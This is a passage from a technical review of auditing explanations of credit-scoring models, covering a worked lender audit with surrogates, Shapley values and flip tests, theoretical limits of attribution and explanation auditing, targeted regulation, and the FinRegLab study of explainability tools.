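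The thresholds also need more work. The variance inflation factor measures how closely the inputs are correlated, and a green rating requires a value below 1, which is mathematically impossible. The scale also rates the credit models of Tiwari and of De Palma and colleagues amber for their ability to rank borrowers, with scores of 0.71 and 0.69. Neither framework's developers checked whether their tests would find faults planted in a model.

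*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports six results separately rather than combining them into an overall rating. They include how well an explanation matches the model, how stable it is and how far different methods agree. Separate results are less convenient for a manager who wants one answer, but they prevent a good result on one measure from cancelling out a bad result on another.

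### The lender's audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor with black-box access has to test the lender's policy that an address must not influence lending decisions. All eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Before sending any queries, the auditor defines influence as a changed decision and counts a single change as a failure.

The auditor begins with a surrogate, a decision tree that applies at most two tests to each applicant. The best first test is whether the applicant has missed a payment. Debt and district are then equally good as the second test, so the software has to break the tie and might choose debt only because that column comes first. The result is "decline if M and D". Its fidelity is 87.5% overall, but only 75% in district K.

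The surrogate is wrong about one kind of applicant, those with a missed payment, low debt and an address in K. The auditor calculates Shapley values for such an applicant's score of 40, using all applicants as the background, and finds that the district contributes 5 points. The district therefore affects the score even though the surrogate omits it. This does not yet show a breach, because the policy applies to decisions rather than scores.

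The auditor then runs the flip test, submitting four pairs of applications that differ only in district. The decision changes only in the pair with a missed payment and low debt, but one change is enough for the lender to fail.

The flip test also explains the size of the attribution. Moving to K adds 10 points in every pair, and the attribution is half that because half of all applicants live there. If the SHAP value had been different, the auditor would have had to check the settings for a problem, such as a background made up only of K residents.

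The auditor then goes back to the surrogate and allows a third question. The new tree's rule is "decline if M and (D or P)", which matches the model's decisions for all eight kinds of applicant. The tree also shows the higher refusal rate in K, which the first tree did not show. With a larger model, the auditor would need to test the corrected surrogate on new cases, because it was adjusted to fit the old ones.

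In the final report, the auditor can now state that the address changes the decision for applicants with a missed payment and low debt, who make up a quarter of K's applicants. The auditor can also report the approval ratio of 0.67, but as a separate finding, because the policy on addresses does not cover group outcomes.

### Interpreting agreement and conflict

Other combinations of results would call for different conclusions.

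| District in the surrogate? | District's attribution | Flip test | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Clearly above zero | Decision changes | The model uses the district and the surrogate is incomplete. Report the breach and correct the surrogate. |
| No | Clearly above zero | No change | The district may affect scores without changing decisions, or the test may have missed the people it affects. Compare scores and test more pairs. |
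| Yes | Clearly above zero | No change | The district may be standing in for another input, such as a branch office. Test that input and compare group outcomes. |
| Yes | Near zero | Decision changes | The attribution may have an unsuitable background. Report the breach and recalculate the attribution. |
| No | Near zero | Decision changes | The effect may be rare. Report the breach and sample the affected group more heavily. |
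| No | Near zero | No change | The auditor found no effect in the cases tested. Compare group outcomes in case another input carries the same information. |

In a failed flip test, two applications that differ only in the flipped attribute get different decisions. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, this proves that the attribute can change a decision, whatever the other layers show. A passed test is weaker evidence because it covers only the pairs that the auditor submitted.

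### When layers share the same evidence

The layers may agree in the last row of the table, the most reassuring one, only because they all miss the same problem. Suppose that 1% of applicants live in K and the auditor uses one random sample of 100 applicants for both the surrogate and the attributions. About 37% of such samples contain nobody from K. The surrogate then cannot include the district, and the district's attribution is zero for everyone in the sample. The two layers agree, but the attributions add no information to the surrogate. A flip test on the same sample could still find the problem, because the auditor changes the applicants' addresses.

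Shared settings can also produce agreement between explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of explanations on each of four datasets, where each explanation came from a particular model and attribution method. The average rank correlation was low, between 0.26 and 0.31. But two of the methods had correlations above 0.91 on three of the datasets when they explained the same neural network and chose their reference cases by the same rule. The researchers attribute this partly to the shared rule.

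They also found that an explanation can be perfectly repeatable because of how the method generates its test cases. In six comparisons, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. When the researchers changed how LIME sampled its test cases and corrected any that broke the rules of network traffic, the average overlap between runs fell from 1 to 0.575.

Agreement over time has similar limits. In Tiwari's credit model, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996, even though some inputs had shifted considerably. The model was the same in both years, so much of this stability is unsurprising. The stability also did not mean that the predictions were good. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.127, compared with 0.133 if every borrower had been given the average default rate.

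Sometimes agreement is the best available measure. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* uses simulated data to test whether explanations cite the variables that really matter. On real data, where nobody knows which variables those are, it measures agreement with the attributions of the system that taught the small model. If the teacher's attributions are wrong, a model that copies them faithfully will still score well.

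Agreement between layers is more convincing when they could have failed for different reasons. An auditor can draw a new sample for each layer, change the background, or look for a different kind of evidence, such as past decisions or the model's code. The lender's audit did none of this. Its three layers all used the same eight outputs, so if the lender had connected the auditor to an old version of the model, all three layers would have described that version.

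### What the audit record must hold

ACCA's *Standard 2300 Performing the engagement*, guidance for internal auditors from a professional body for accountants, gives a practical test for an audit file. Another person should be able to open it, repeat the work and reach materially the same conclusion. For a layered audit, that requires at least the following:

| What to record | Entry for the lender's audit |
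|---|---|
| The rule, its definitions and the pass mark, with the date the auditor fixed them | An address must not change a decision; no exceptions |
| The model version, data preparation and decision threshold | The version supplied to the auditor; decline at 40 |
| The level of access, and every query with its output | Black-box access; eight queries, with scores and decisions |
| The sample and the number of cases in each group | All eight kinds of applicant, weighted equally; four in K and four outside |
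| Every surrogate tried, with its settings and its fidelity by group | Two questions: 75% in K, 100% outside. Three questions: 100% in both |
| The attribution method, the output explained, the background and the treatment of correlated features | Exact Shapley values for the score; all applicants as background; features filled in independently |
| Each policy check, including the cases that failed | Four pairs; one changed from accept at 30 to decline at 40 |
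| Conflicts between layers and how the auditor resolved them | The first surrogate omitted the district; the attribution and flip test led to a correction |
| Software versions and random seeds | Version of the tree software and its rule for breaking ties; no random sampling |

The entry on ties matters because a second auditor whose software broke the tie the other way would get a first surrogate that includes the district and omits debt. Without the entry, that auditor might suspect a mistake.

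Larger models need more files. Tiwari stores the model, data preparation, probability adjustment, SHAP explainer and decision threshold separately, and reloads them to check that the outputs are the same. De Palma and colleagues recommend that internal auditors work in the same computing environment as the developers, so that differences between software versions do not affect the results. The auditor should list anything that is missing, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues do for the missing details another team would need to rerun their experiments exactly.

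An exact rerun, with the same data and random seeds, mainly checks for calculation mistakes. Repeating the audit with a new sample tests the finding better. The numbers may then differ slightly, but ACCA's test requires only materially the same conclusion. In the lender's audit, an attribution of 4.8 instead of 5 would not change the conclusion, but a flip test that no longer changed any decisions would overturn it.

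A complete record can still be fabricated. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error, points out that rerunning recorded steps can verify the record but not the honesty of the person who made it. A second auditor could recalculate every surrogate and attribution from the lender's eight stored outputs and get the same results even if somebody had invented those outputs. To rule that out, the auditor would have to query the model again.

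## What mathematical results say an audit can establish

Mathematics can sometimes establish in advance whether a test is capable of finding a problem, which an auditor cannot learn by repeating the test and getting the same answer. Some theorems show that a certain kind of evidence cannot answer a question, and others give a number of queries that is enough to answer it. Most of these are worst-case results. A single model on which a method fails is enough to prove that it fails in the worst case, so the models that lenders actually build may be easier to audit.

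### Attributions and changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions from methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing for predicting how changing a feature would change a model's output. For example, a refused applicant may be unable to infer from a positive attribution for debt whether paying some off would lower the risk score.

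A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output over the background distribution. The Shapley values for the lender's applicants meet this condition. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice: the attribution is the output at x minus the average output. The slope at x plays no part. Suppose the lender measured debt on a scale from −1 to 1, with applicants spread evenly along it, and debt affected the risk score in one of two ways:

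f(x) = x

g(x) = 1 + 3x when x is below 0, and 1 − x otherwise

Both functions average zero over the scale and equal 0.5 at x = 0.5, so an applicant at that point gets an attribution of 0.5 under either one. But paying off a little debt lowers the applicant's risk score under f and raises it under g.

The general proof works the same way. Whatever the model does near the applicant, it can be changed elsewhere so that its average produces any desired attribution. Models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant can therefore share an attribution, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any rule for turning attributions into answers. The rule's worst-case chance of detecting an effect that exists and its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that there is none cannot add up to more than 1, a total that a coin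 toss also achieves.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must vary over a continuous range, with part of the background lying outside the neighbourhood the applicant asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the bent ones, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. The lender's three yes-or-no facts do not meet the first assumption. Knowing the form of a model can also make an attribution informative, though an auditor with black-box access rarely knows enough for this. If an auditor knew that the lender added a fixed number of points for district K, and that half the background lived there, an attribution of 5 would imply a penalty of 10.

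Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, since real models are not built to defeat an explanation method. For one family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the images. These experiments are evidence about typical small networks rather than a proof, but they suggest that the theorem is relevant in practice.

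Their remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the auditor knows that the output cannot change faster than some rate L, and wants to find out whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by ε. The auditor tries n random values of the feature within that range and reports an effect if the output ever moves by more than ε. This test never raises a false alarm, and its worst-case chance of detecting a real effect is

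1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to reach just over 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing therefore takes few queries when the auditor suspects one feature, but many when used as a general search.

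### Explanations that the lender may have invented

The attributions discussed so far were calculated honestly, but a lender explaining its own refusals could invent the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants, or a charity acting for them, could detect this by pooling their letters. The auditor in their model has a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation each received, and cannot submit any applications.

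An explanation here consists of a region of cases and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. If a lender's refusal letter gives "a missed payment and an address in district K" as the reason, it implies that the lender declines everyone with both. The auditor can look for other such people in the sample and check whether the lender declined them too. An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the region, and the auditor wants to estimate the proportion of the lender's explanations that fail.

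The number of letters an auditor needs depends mainly on the size of the regions. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all applicants, the required sample grows roughly as 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, whatever method the auditor uses, a smaller sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. Their proof constructs models that nobody can tell apart without seeing several people from the same region. They also prove that a sample proportional to 1/λ is enough if the auditor also allows for the precision required. The auditor splits this sample in two and uses the people in one part to check the explanations in the other.

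If 1% of applicants live in K and half of them have missed a payment, the region in the example letter contains 0.5% of applicants. A pool of 1,000 letters would include about five from that region. Those five might expose a blatant lie, but they are too few to measure a modest error rate.

The region an explanation covers can become far smaller as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any explanation that applies a linear rule within a ball around it either is wrong on at least a sixth of that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg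 argue, without measuring it, that explanations of images cover similarly small regions in practice.

They are more optimistic about anchors for tables with few features, because these anchors can cover enough people to check. The lower bound does not apply to the lender's original example. The theorem requires at least one feature that varies continuously, but each of the lender's eight kinds of applicant makes up an eighth of the total, so no region can be smaller than that. Shapley values do not fit the framework because they come with neither a region nor a local rule. This does not count in SHAP's favour, since a SHAP chart gives applicants nothing to compare with their neighbours' decisions.

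An auditor who could choose the model's inputs would be in a much stronger position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but don't specify what kind. With black-box access, an auditor could invent a few hundred realistic applicants with a missed payment and an address in K, and submit them all, however rare such people are. Even then, a matching rule is only a minimum requirement, because an accurate letter can still omit the district.

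### When explanations save queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) makes the opposite assumptions, that the provider is honest and that the auditor chooses the queries. Each query returns a decision and an explanation. The auditor knows the model's type and wants to know whether a particular feature can ever change a decision.

Without explanations, the auditor can run the earlier flip test on random pairs of cases. Explanations may or may not improve on this:

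| Type of model | Explanation returned | Worst-case number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δ) |
| Linear | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Anchor | Roughly d log(1/ε), about the same as without anchors |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Proportional to the number of nodes |

Here ε is the minimum share of pairs in which the feature must matter for the auditor to catch it reliably, δ is the accepted chance of missing it, and d is the number of features.

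The single query works because a linear classifier has a flat boundary between its two decisions. The shortest route from any case to that boundary is perpendicular to it, so the route's direction gives the relative weights of the features. The lender's decisions happen to fit a linear rule, "decline if 2M + D + P is above 2.5". For the applicant with a missed payment, low debt and an address in K, the shortest route to the boundary lowers M by 0.17 and D and P by 0.08 each. The change in P shows that the district affects the decision, and the proportions match the weights of 2, 1 and 1.

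However, an applicant cannot have 83% of a missed payment. A lender that only considers changes that are realistic for applicants might answer that it would have accepted this one without the missed payment, and the auditor would learn nothing about the district. The result requires a counterfactual to be the nearest point among all possible numerical inputs, and a counterfactual in a letter to a customer would rarely meet that definition.

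Anchors can be useless in the worst case because an honest anchor may extend only away from the decision boundary, covering inputs whose decision was never in doubt. For a decision tree, the auditor sees the path behind each decision, changes one answer on it to reach another branch, and continues until the feature appears or no branches remain. In experiments on standard datasets, Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors saved a significant number of queries and that trees usually took far fewer queries than they had nodes, so the worst case understates the usual benefit.

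Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy for a finite list of possible models. The auditor discards every model that conflicts with the answers so far, chooses the next query to eliminate as many of the rest as possible, and stops when the property being audited has the same value in every remaining model. This works only for what they call testable properties, which depend entirely on the model's outputs, so it cannot establish a lender's motive for penalizing K.

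The assumption that the lender is honest matters more when an explanation suggests that the district has no effect on decisions. A dishonest lender may have written the explanation to give that impression, so the auditor still has to test pairs of applications that differ only in district. If the explanation suggests that the district does affect decisions, the auditor can confirm this with one such pair.

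### The length of a complete explanation

For a description of the whole model, an auditor would ideally have something short that leaves nothing out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that this is impossible when a model performs well at a sufficiently complex task. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. They measure the complexity of the task by the length of the shortest program that turns an input into the correct output, known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Leaving out minor terms, their inequality is

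prediction error + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the task

with each quantity measured in bits and averaged over inputs. The prediction error is small when the model gives the correct output a high probability.

The reasoning comes from data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to write the correct output in a compact code, in which likely outputs take few bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the correct output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. Suppose the shortest program typically takes 100,000 bits and a good model's code takes 20,000. The explanation must then contain at least about 80,000 bits, or more than 11,000 characters of plain text, for a single input. An explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long.

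Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain the parts of a model that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume every readable explanation of a large model is incomplete. Their theorem does not cover nearly faithful explanations. They accept that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a practical task, so an auditor cannot use the inequality to find the minimum length for a given model.

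The result also has almost no bearing on credit decisions. A program that prints "accept" or "decline" is always short, so the right-hand side of the inequality is tiny however complicated the lender's model is. The rule "decline if M and (D or P)" is both short and completely faithful to the lender's decisions. The result matters for models that write text or produce images.

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) summarizes a result by Rao that is more relevant to surrogates. Rao shows that an explanatory model much simpler than the original, again measured by program length, must make errors too large to ignore. The auditor still has to find out whether those errors affect the residents of K.

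### How much masked queries can reveal

Karakaya and Ercetin study a different obstacle. Even if a simple explanation exists, the auditor may not have enough queries to find it. They compare the random queries of KernelSHAP and LIME to a noisy channel whose message is the list of features that matter. Each query conveys a limited amount of information about that list.

If 5 features out of 30 matter, there are 142,506 possible lists, and identifying the right one takes 17.1 bits. For a linear model with random noise, the most that one query can convey is

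½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

which is half a bit when the two variances are equal. The auditor therefore needs at least 35 queries. Estimating a number for each of the 30 features, to a precision of one part in a hundred, takes about 199 bits and so about 400 queries. If the explanation requires more bits per query than the line can carry, the chance of error approaches 100% as the number of queries and the amount to be recovered grow together. No cleverer choice of queries and no amount of computing power can prevent this.

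They also prove the converse for linear models with Gaussian noise. When the requirement is below the limit, a search through every possible list eventually finds the right one. In simulations with 12 features, 2 of which mattered, this search started to succeed close to the theoretical limit. The types of regression associated with the usual software, LIME and KernelSHAP, needed more queries, and KernelSHAP's type needed the most. In another experiment, they divided a photograph into segments and allowed 300 queries. The recovered explanation was accurate with well under 150 segments and deteriorated badly as the number approached 300.

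An auditor who can make only a limited number of queries can therefore get a more reliable explanation by grouping features, but will not know which feature in a group is responsible. The limit is less strict for an ordinary scoring model than for a noisy one. An ordinary model always gives the same output for the same input, and Karakaya and Ercetin treat its departures from a straight line as random noise. They say this gives a lower bound on the information a query can provide, so the real model may reveal more. The calculated threshold is therefore a useful guide, but it does not prove that fewer queries must fail.

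### Global explanations with guarantees

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for two types of explanation, explaining a whole model takes less computation than explaining one decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the decision the same with at least a chosen probability, as an anchor does. A contrastive reason is a set of features that, when changed, alters the decision with at least a chosen probability. The local version of each concerns one case, and the global version averages over all cases. Both versions should be minimal, meaning that the auditor could not drop any of the features.

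The obvious way to find a minimal set of features is to start with all of them fixed and remove them one at a time for as long as the probability stays high enough. This is reliable only if fixing an extra feature never lowers the probability. The table shows why that condition matters for the lender's model. It gives the chance that a random applicant who shares the fixed features gets the same decision.

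| Features fixed | For the applicant who scores 40 | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| M | 75% | 81% |
| M and D | 50% | 88% |
| M and P | 100% | 88% |
| M, D and P | 100% | 100% |

The lender declines three-quarters of the people who have missed a payment, but only half of those who have also kept their debt low. Fixing this applicant's low debt therefore makes the refusal harder to predict. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for every model, fixing an additional feature never makes decisions harder to predict when averaged over everyone, so the one-at-a-time procedure always works for global explanations.

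When the population is a fixed dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, meaning that the work grows manageably with the number of features and records. Finding a minimal local explanation for a neural network or a collection of trees is NP-hard, so no efficient method can succeed in every case if the conjecture that P and NP differ is true. This is again a worst-case result, but an auditor can find every local reason in the lender's model by checking eight subsets of features.

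Finding the smallest explanation is harder than finding one from which nothing can be removed. If the features are independent, a simple procedure can find a global explanation whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest. For contrastive explanations, that factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For local explanations, no efficient method can guarantee any such factor, even when the dataset has only one record.

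A guaranteed explanation can still leave out the feature the auditor is looking for. If the required probability is 85%, the procedure can drop either debt or the district from the lender's three features, but not both. "M and D" is therefore a valid minimal explanation, even though it omits the district. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the one the software returns may depend heavily on how it breaks ties.

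The guarantee also covers only the dataset. If no two applicants in it have the same income, fixing the income picks out a single record, so income alone appears to determine every decision. The auditor would have to group incomes into ranges for the explanation to be meaningful.

### Aiming the audit at the suspected harm

If every readable description of a complex model is incomplete, the auditor has to choose what the description should include. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this choice as an economic problem. A regulator oversees a lender whose aims differ from the regulator's, and can examine only a simple description of the lender's model, such as how the model depends on a few variables. The regulator announces the rules, and the lender then builds the model that serves it best among those that will pass.

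The 2021 version of their paper includes an example with two facts about each applicant: whether they have defaulted before and whether they make heavy use of existing credit. Heavy users pay high fees, so the lender would like to give them better credit scores than their chance of repayment justifies. Suppose they make up a fifth of applicants, and past defaults are equally common among heavy users and everyone else. The lender could add 8 points to heavy users' scores and take 2 points from all the others without changing the average score of people with a past default or of people without one. A regulator who compared only those two averages would find nothing wrong. Comparing heavy users with other applicants would show that the gap between their average scores had moved by 10 points.

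A tool designed to summarize the model's average behaviour may well make the uninformative comparison. In the example, past defaults divide applicants more evenly than credit use does, so they account for more of the model's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an agnostic explainer and prove it generally inferior to a targeted one, which examines the features where the lender's interests and the regulator's are likely to diverge. According to the 2021 version, a targeted audit can remove the distortion completely if the description has at least as many dimensions as the distortion. The 2023 version makes the weaker claim that such audits are a second-best solution.

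This gives a theoretical reason why the best short surrogate of the lender's model missed the penalty on K. A regulator worried about the district should ask how it affects the model's scores, even if it explains very little of their variation.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Allowing only simple, fully transparent models stops the lender from hiding a distortion but reduces accuracy. In this theory, the restriction is worthwhile only if the two sides' aims are far apart or the loss of accuracy is small. Judging the lender purely by results can punish it for bad luck, such as defaults caused by a recession, and a well-intentioned lender might respond by rejecting every risky applicant.

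Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on credit bureau data, with a simulated lender that trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 features. Without regulation, its approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants. An agnostic audit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted audit reduced it almost to zero. Restricting the lender to a linear regression on a few variables narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. A regression on a few variables is a much weaker model than an explainable boosting machine, so this result does not refute Rudin's case for readable models.

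The main objection to targeting is that the regulator has to know what to target. In the theory, the lender also knows the audit rule in advance, so it has an incentive to move a distortion to features that the audit ignores. Broad tools such as surrogates and attributions therefore remain useful for finding possible targets, even though in the theory a targeted test is better once the regulator has a target.

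In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) extend the argument to the timing of an audit. They favour rules that apply to the trained model and can be checked by a regulator before the lender uses it. The regulator can then test the lender's own choices under controlled conditions, before the model harms anyone or a change in the economy distorts the results. They acknowledge that such tests may cost more than measuring outcomes, which could deter a regulator with few resources. A lender could also change its model after passing.

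## Tests of audit tools on credit and other scoring models

The theorems in the previous section mostly describe worst-case models. To test audit tools on ordinary models, researchers train their own, run the tools on them and score the results. The scoring has to be indirect when the data is real, because nobody knows for certain which features a correct explanation would include. Researchers can instead generate synthetic data and choose which features matter, but that data may have little in common with a lender's.

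### The FinRegLab study

The closest thing to a test of a whole layered audit comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, and Stanford's business school. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) updates results the team first published in 2022. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, who led the Stanford side, also worked on the theory of targeted audits described above.

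Seven companies that sell tools for examining models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added their own open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. All the tools worked on the same set of models, which the researchers had trained on US credit bureau records to predict credit card default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each, while boosted trees and a larger neural network used 652. Some companies also built models of their own.

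The companies had three tasks, each based on a duty of US lenders:

- for 3,000 refused applicants, name the four features behind each refusal;
- name the ten features most responsible for differences in predicted risk between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and suggest fairer models;
- name the ten features that matter most to the model as a whole, and explain why its behaviour changed on data from another period.

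The researchers scored the tools' answers on fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity here means how reliably a tool identifies features that matter to the model's output. Consistency is how often different tools identify the same features. Usability is whether an answer helps with its intended task, such as getting a refused applicant approved later.

### Scoring explanations without an answer key

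For refusals, the first fidelity test looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If the model accepted that applicant, something other than the four features must have affected the decision. The second test improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell.

The researchers then repeated both tests with four features picked at random. In the second test, they also tried the features most closely correlated with the named ones, which is a harder comparison. If a tool names a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses, it will probably beat a random choice, but it should lose to the feature the model uses.

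The invented lender's applicant who scores 40 shows that the neighbour test can catch a tool that ignores the signs of attributions, since here the formula supplies the right answer. SHAP attributes 12.5 points to the missed payment, −12.5 to the low debt and 5 to district K. If the refusal letter has room for two reasons, a tool that picks the largest positive values names the missed payment and the district, and the lender declines everyone who shares both. A tool that ignores the signs names the missed payment and the low debt, but the lender accepts half of the applicants who share those two facts. The second tool therefore does badly on the test, which is the correct result because low debt counted in this applicant's favour.

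But the test can miss an omission. For the applicant who scores 70, "missed payment and high debt" would get a perfect result because the lender declines everyone with both, even though this explanation omits the district's ten points.

### Reasons for refusal

Four of the SHAP entries picked the largest positive values. The table compares their average results with those of three LIME entries and with random features.

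| Test | Model | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours the model accepted (lower is better) | Complex | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| | Logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Change in predicted default risk, in percentage points | Complex | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| | Logistic regression | −7 | −12 | +1 |
| Refused applicants approved after the change | Complex | 13% | 3% | 2% |
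| | Logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP entries beat both random and correlated features every time. LIME beat these baselines in only about half of the comparisons in the second test, and improving the features it identified raised the predicted risk slightly on average. Two other SHAP entries ignored the signs of the SHAP values, and the model accepted up to 24% of their neighbours, so the small decision of whether to use the signs made a large difference to the quality of SHAP's output.

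LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on average in the second test. A lender that chose its explanation tool for a simple model would need to test the tool again after switching to a complex one.

Even good tools often gave different reasons. Two of the better SHAP entries shared an average of 2.4 out of four features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of this disagreement disappears when similar features are grouped, but their figures for refusals support this only weakly. Sorting the features into 14 categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised the overlap on complex models from 1.8 to 2.3. Sorting them by loan type raised it to 3.1, but with only four types, tools will often agree by chance.

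The reasons also depended on the model. The boosted trees and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate, but only 30% of the reasons SHAP gave for the same applicants were common to both models. Two models can use different features to reach similar predictions, so this may not be a fault in SHAP. But the reasons in a refusal letter describe one lender's model and may be a poor guide to how the next lender will decide.

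### Turning reasons into advice

The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. This was much easier for the simple models. On average, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, 36% under the boosted trees and 27% under the larger neural network.

The tools with the highest approval rates suggested changes that few applicants could make. With the boosted trees, one tool got 98% of applicants approved but suggested an average of 235 changes per person. The least successful tool suggested four changes and got 7% approved. With the logistic regression, one tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were outside the range the researchers had seen applicants make in a year.

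Part of the difficulty arose because the researchers picked refused applicants at random, so many were far from the approval threshold. But for about a third of applicants, a company's suggested changes also included none of the features that the same company had identified as reasons for the refusal. A letter can therefore explain a refusal accurately without helping the applicant much in getting approved.

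### Finding the causes of group disparities

The researchers tested the features blamed for disparities by reweighting the data until a feature had about the same distribution in both groups. If bankruptcies caused the disparity, for example, giving the two groups equal numbers of bankruptcies should reduce it. They measured the effect on the ratio of the groups' approval rates and on the gap in their average predicted risk.

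The tools differed mainly in whether they accounted for how much the model used a feature. The table shows how often each type of tool improved the approval ratio more than random features did.

| How the tool chose features | Entries | One feature equalized | Three features equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance and correlation with group membership | 6 | 98% | 83% |
| LIME or permutation importance and correlation with group membership | 2 | 88% | 94% |
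| No measure of importance to the model | 3 | 19% | 38% |

The third type included a method that many lenders have used with simple models. It neutralizes one feature at a time, by removing or replacing unusual values, and checks whether the disparity shrinks. The other weak method looked for features that predicted an applicant's group. It didn't examine the credit model, so it could attribute the disparity to a feature that the model didn't use.

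A weakness of reweighting is that it also changes everything correlated with the chosen feature. In the earlier example of a branch office that serves only K, equalizing the branch between ethnic groups would also equalize the district. A tool that attributed the disparity to the branch would therefore score as well as one that attributed it to the district, even if the formula ignored the branch. The test can show that a feature is connected to a disparity, but not that the model uses that feature.

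A second test avoided this problem by changing only the ten named features, and the results were much weaker. On the boosted trees, 68% of the entries reduced the gap in average predicted risk, but only 4% improved the approval ratio. The average ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.51, which made the disparity worse. According to the study's summary, some tools can find features whose improvement reduces disparities, but on the complex models this was mostly true of predicted risk and not of loan approvals.

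### Repairing a disparity

Lenders have traditionally tried to make a model fairer by finding the features behind a disparity and dropping them, and two companies recommended this. On the boosted trees, one recommendation reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the worst attempts reduced accuracy without making the model any fairer. A third company suggested giving some training records more weight than others, which changed almost nothing.

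Three automated searches did better. One trained the model both to be accurate and to keep the gap between groups small. Another combined that approach with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks for disparities and its findings feed back into training. The third tried many combinations of features and settings without using race, and left the lender to compare the resulting models.

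The original boosted trees approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants when the lender accepted anyone with a predicted default risk below 20%. The fairest models from the three searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and white approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points. These changes would lift the ratio of minority to white approval rates from about 0.72 to above 0.8 for all three models. The models also approved more people who went on to default. Among minority applicants, the false approval rate rose by 7, 8 and 16 points.

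The improvements largely held up on a second dataset, in which about 30% of applicants were minorities instead of 20%. When the companies repeated their searches on this population without knowing anyone's race, the same gain in fairness reduced accuracy by only one or two percentage points more, measured by how well the model ranked defaulters above other borrowers. This matters because some lenders fear that using race to train a model counts as disparate treatment, even when the purpose is to reduce a disparity.

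The same team had already reported the main result in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022). There, the team suggests that the automated searches did better because they covered more features and took fairness into account from the start. Dropping a feature can also fail because other features carry the same information, as the branch office does for the district.

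Dropping features did sometimes help the logistic regression, partly because the researchers let the software choose replacements for them. It also gave one company's own model a much better approval ratio, but did not narrow the gap in average predicted risk. Still, the results are a good reason to separate diagnosis from repair, because correctly identifying the features behind a disparity does not show that removing them will fix it.

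### Explaining the whole model

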